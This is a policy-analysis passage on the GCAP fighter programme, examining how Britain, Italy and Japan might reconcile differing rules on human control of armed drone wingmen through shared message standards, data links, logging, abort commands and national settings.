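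The Typhoon is a loose precedent for one partner's policy restricting what another can do with an aircraft they built together. Britain signed a memorandum in 2018 for the sale of 48 Typhoons to Saudi Arabia, but Germany vetoed the export over human rights abuses and lifted its veto only in early 2024, according to the House of Commons Defence Committee.

This precedent is weaker than it looks, because the GCAP partners seem to have tried to avoid repeating it. Article 50 of the Convention requires each government to support its partners' exports as far as possible and provides for high-level consultations if one has concerns, but it does not mention a veto. Governments that agreed to this rule for exports probably did not want one country's weapons policy to bind the others automatically.

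Article 11 is also a doubtful basis for imposing Japan's policy. It most obviously covers rules such as those on airworthiness. Japan could argue that A-2 is also a regulatory requirement, but the guideline is not a law, and the ministry can rewrite it at any time.

No single country is strictest on everything. On one reading of A-2, Japan might reject a wingman that picks its own targets from a class the pilot has approved, while Italy and Britain would allow it within limits. Italy objects most clearly to a wingman that changes its own mission. Britain is firmest in holding that weapons without suitable human involvement are unlawful. A design that satisfied the strictest partner on every point would have to combine limits from all three, and no government has publicly asked for one.

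### If each air force chooses its own level

The Convention allows for national differences. Under Article 12, the Agency signs contracts for the joint requirements and, "where requested, single or dual nation requirements". Britain and Italy could therefore jointly order a function without Japan. The British government has also told the House of Commons Defence Committee that the industrial partnership supports each country's "Freedom of Action and Freedom of Modification".

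The programme's designers want to keep their choice of weapons and drones open. In November 2025 Group Captain Bill Sanders, who leads the British requirements team, said that the fighter should be able to carry any weapon from the three partners, NATO or the United States, and work with any uncrewed wingman (Kington, 2025, *GCAP fighter jet designers push to keep weapons, drone options open*). Douglas Barrie of the International Institute for Strategic Studies expected Britain, Japan and Italy each to have its own wingmen, though he thought they might eventually settle on a shared one.

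The national drone plans support Barrie's forecast:

| Country | Wingman plans | Link to GCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | StormFighter, an armed wingman: demonstrator in 2027, in operation by about 2030 | Will serve with Typhoon and F-35 first, then with the GCAP fighter |
| Japan | Three years of concept design, due to begin in fiscal 2026 | Due to enter service with the first production fighters in 2035 |
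| Italy | Options raised by Leonardo's former head, including a converted jet trainer or a Turkish drone | No government programme announced |

Britain has changed its plans for uncrewed aircraft before. In 2021 it began Project Mosquito, a £30 million programme for an uncrewed fighter, and cancelled it less than 18 months later in favour of smaller and cheaper aircraft. A strategy published in March 2024 then gave priority to drones that the air force could accept losing, with more complex ones to follow. After reviewing this history, the House of Commons Defence Committee recommended that the GCAP fighter be flexible enough to work with a range of future drones. In the House of Lords, Baroness Chapman, a Foreign Office minister, said that "for the UK" the fighter would be part of a wider system that included uncrewed aircraft (Hansard (2024)), which suggests that Britain does not expect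 its partners to buy the same system.

Japan is also developing its own drone software in the "AI for UAV" research project, which its Ministry of Defense began before GCAP existed. This software could give Japan a wingman whose behaviour its own reviewers can inspect without asking Leonardo or BAE Systems for their data. But the project does not commit Japan to using the software, and officials have acknowledged that Japan might buy a foreign wingman instead.

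All of this is good evidence that the partners will fly different drones, but weaker evidence that they will have different rules for firing. A fighter can "work with" a drone just by receiving its radar picture, and Sanders was talking about supplies and cost when he asked for flexibility. Jorge Tamarit-Degenhardt, the head of Eurofighter, said at the same conference that such flexibility could be expensive when one fighter has to be adapted to many customers' different wingmen, and told Kington that "we don't have infinite resources".

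Japan would also have to decide whether to accept a function that only its partners had ordered, and its answer would depend on how autonomous the function was. Japan's reviewers apply A-2 to Japanese projects, so even if they objected to approving a class of target, that need not stop Britain and Italy from paying for the function themselves. But Japan also holds that no country should be permitted to develop lethal weapons that operate completely without human involvement, so a separate contract would not resolve the disagreement if its partners ordered such a weapon.

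### What is hard to vary, and what is easy

The parts of the design that the fighter shares with every drone are the hardest for one country to change alone. The most important is probably the set of messages that the fighter and a drone can exchange. One message might mean "attack track 14", and another "attack any hostile bomber in this area until 14:30". If the partners define only the first, no pilot can approve a class of target until Edgewing changes and retests the software. If they define both, Japan will have helped to build a fighter that can give the second order, even if Japanese pilots never give it.

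The data link is also difficult to replace later, because it affects the antennas, the encryption and how easily an enemy can detect the aircraft. How much data it must carry depends on what the pilot is supposed to check. A target's position and speed fit into a few dozen bytes, while a useful infrared image may need a hundred thousand bytes or more. If one air force wanted its pilots to look at every target, the link would have to carry images from several wingmen at once. The other air forces would have to accept the link's cost and weight, but could transmit less in combat to stay hidden.

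Logging also has to be designed early. To find out why a wingman attacked the wrong aircraft, investigators need to know what its sensors detected, what the software recommended, what the pilot saw and when the pilot approved the shot. These records come from at least two aircraft, so their clocks and data formats must match. A common log would help meet Japan's rule on verification and support the responsible chain of command that Britain and Italy insist on. The three countries would need to compromise little to adopt one, although each might refuse to let the others read its logs.

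An abort command has to work at every step from the cockpit to the weapon. The pilot needs a control, the link must carry the command as a high-priority message, the wingman must carry it out at every stage, and the missile needs a receiver to get it after release. The need for a receiver conflicts with Sanders's wish for the fighter to carry almost any weapon. He wants it to be able to switch to unguided bombs once the enemy's defences are weaker, and nobody can stop an unguided bomb after release. The partners could require an abort function up to the moment of release on every aircraft, but requiring that weapons can be stopped in flight would rule out many of the weapons he wants.

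Other limits are easy to vary because ground crews can load them before a flight. These include:

- how long a pilot has to veto a shot, or whether the wingman needs positive approval;
- which types of target a wingman may attack, over what area and for how long;
- what it does when the link fails;
- who has permission to change any of these settings.

The three countries could also fairly easily choose different drones, provided that each drone can process the fighter's messages. Japan could buy one that rejects any command to attack a class of target, even if the British and Italian drones accept such commands.

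Using settings as limits requires a lot of testing, because engineers have to test the combinations that air forces will use. Four veto times, three rules for a failed link and five types of target already make sixty combinations. A government can also loosen a setting as easily as it tightened it, possibly overnight during a war and without telling its partners. Designers set a much firmer limit when they leave a message undefined.

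A partner that is strict about human control can often get what it needs by adding features to the common design, such as a better picture of the target, a log or an abort control. The other air forces can use these or ignore them. The partners' needs conflict only when one wants to leave out a function that another wants, and even then they may be able to put the function in a national drone.

The timetable makes the messages more urgent than the settings. Edgewing's current contract runs until the end of 2027. Japan is due to finish its research on AI for drones by March 2028 and the concept design of its wingman around March 2029, while Britain hopes to fly a StormFighter demonstrator in 2027. If the partners need a message standard before Japan has designed its wingman, they may well start from the one Britain already uses. Japan could then adopt British assumptions about what a pilot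 may order without anyone having debated them as policy.

### If the positions are already close enough

The three positions may not conflict over the fighter itself, because it will have a pilot in 2035 and all three governments accept a design in which the pilot approves each shot. Berthon told the House of Commons Defence Committee that AI offered greater opportunity, but that the fighter would probably operate in a heavily contested environment that "requires the use of humans", particularly for the use of force. In December 2024 Maria Eagle, a British defence minister, wrote that pilots would still have a crucial role when the aircraft entered service. The tasks the British government has described for AI on board, such as directing sensors and sorting data, all support a pilot's decision.

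The companies have used similar language. Edgewing expects the pilot to act as a "flying team captain", and BAE Systems promises to keep meaningful human command and control. If officials and companies already intend to keep a person in charge of firing, Japan's refusal does not require them to change their plans.

These statements are less specific than they sound. Berthon was describing the conditions in which the aircraft would fight, and did not promise that a person would approve every target. If a pilot approves a whole class of targets, a human has still allowed the use of force. BAE has not specified what human command means at each step, and neither GIGO nor Edgewing appears to have published a rule on who releases a wingman's weapons. The clearest statements are British and do not commit Italy or Japan.

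British officials have been careful to keep other possibilities open. James Cartlidge, then minister for defence procurement, told MPs in March 2024 that Britain would obey international law, but "should be wary of overly restraining our development efforts" because its adversaries might ignore such norms. The head of the Royal Air Force thought an uncrewed version of the fighter was "absolutely" possible in the longer term. The government told the House of Commons Defence Committee that it expects the drones around the fighter to have "a high degree of autonomy" and plans continuous upgrades as AI improves. RUSI has likewise advised the partners to agree on an initial capability and choose a design they can expand later.

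The positions are therefore close enough for the crewed fighter the partners plan to fly in 2035, as long as its pilot approves each shot. They may not be close enough for the armed wingmen, especially when jamming prevents a pilot from approving individual targets. The partners will most likely handle this by setting different levels of authority, since they have separate drone programmes and the right to order national functions. Nobody has announced such an arrangement, and the partners would still need to agree on the messages and data links it would require.

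### What new members could change

A new partner government could bring its own policy on autonomous weapons into the programme. This has become more likely since France, Germany and Spain cancelled their rival fighter in June 2026. The British government responded by repeating that GCAP was open in principle to new partners and that it would decide on them jointly with Italy and Japan, UK Defence Journal reported.

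Canada has come closest to joining so far. As an observer, it can learn more about the programme's organisation, capabilities, industrial arrangements and security requirements, according to the ministers' joint statement in J-Defense's *カナダがGCAPにオブザーバー参加、日英伊加の防衛相が共同声明(7月21日)* (2026). Only parties to the Convention sit on the Steering Committee, so Canada cannot vote on what the fighter does. If Canada became a full member, agreeing on autonomy would probably not be much harder, because it sponsored the 2023 draft articles on autonomous weapons with Britain and Japan.

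Germany and Spain both joined Italy in the 2025 European paper on the human element. If they joined the programme, three of the five member governments would have supported that approach, and Italy might find it easier to get a rule on changes of mission into the requirements. This is speculation, since neither has joined and a country's air force might not ask for what its government supported in Geneva.

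A new member could cause delay even if it agreed with the others about autonomy. Airforce Technology pointed out that GIGO would have to revisit the national requirements. Phillipson told the House of Commons Defence Committee that adding partners after development work had begun would be "extremely disruptive", but could be manageable during production. Japan has been wary of extra partners from the start. Viscount Trenchard, an adviser to Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, told the House of Lords that most of his Japanese contacts on the project had at first resisted including Italy, because they thought two countries would be less prone to delay than three (Hansard). But Marco Zoff, Edgewing's chief executive, insists that the company can take in more industrial partners without undue delay, though Aviation Week headlined an article *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter*.

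Admitting a new member is one of the few decisions on which the Convention guarantees every partner a veto. Japan, Italy or Britain could use that veto to insist that a newcomer accept a common rule on engagement authority. They would first have to agree on the rule among themselves, and doing so would be much cheaper before Edgewing finishes the detailed design.
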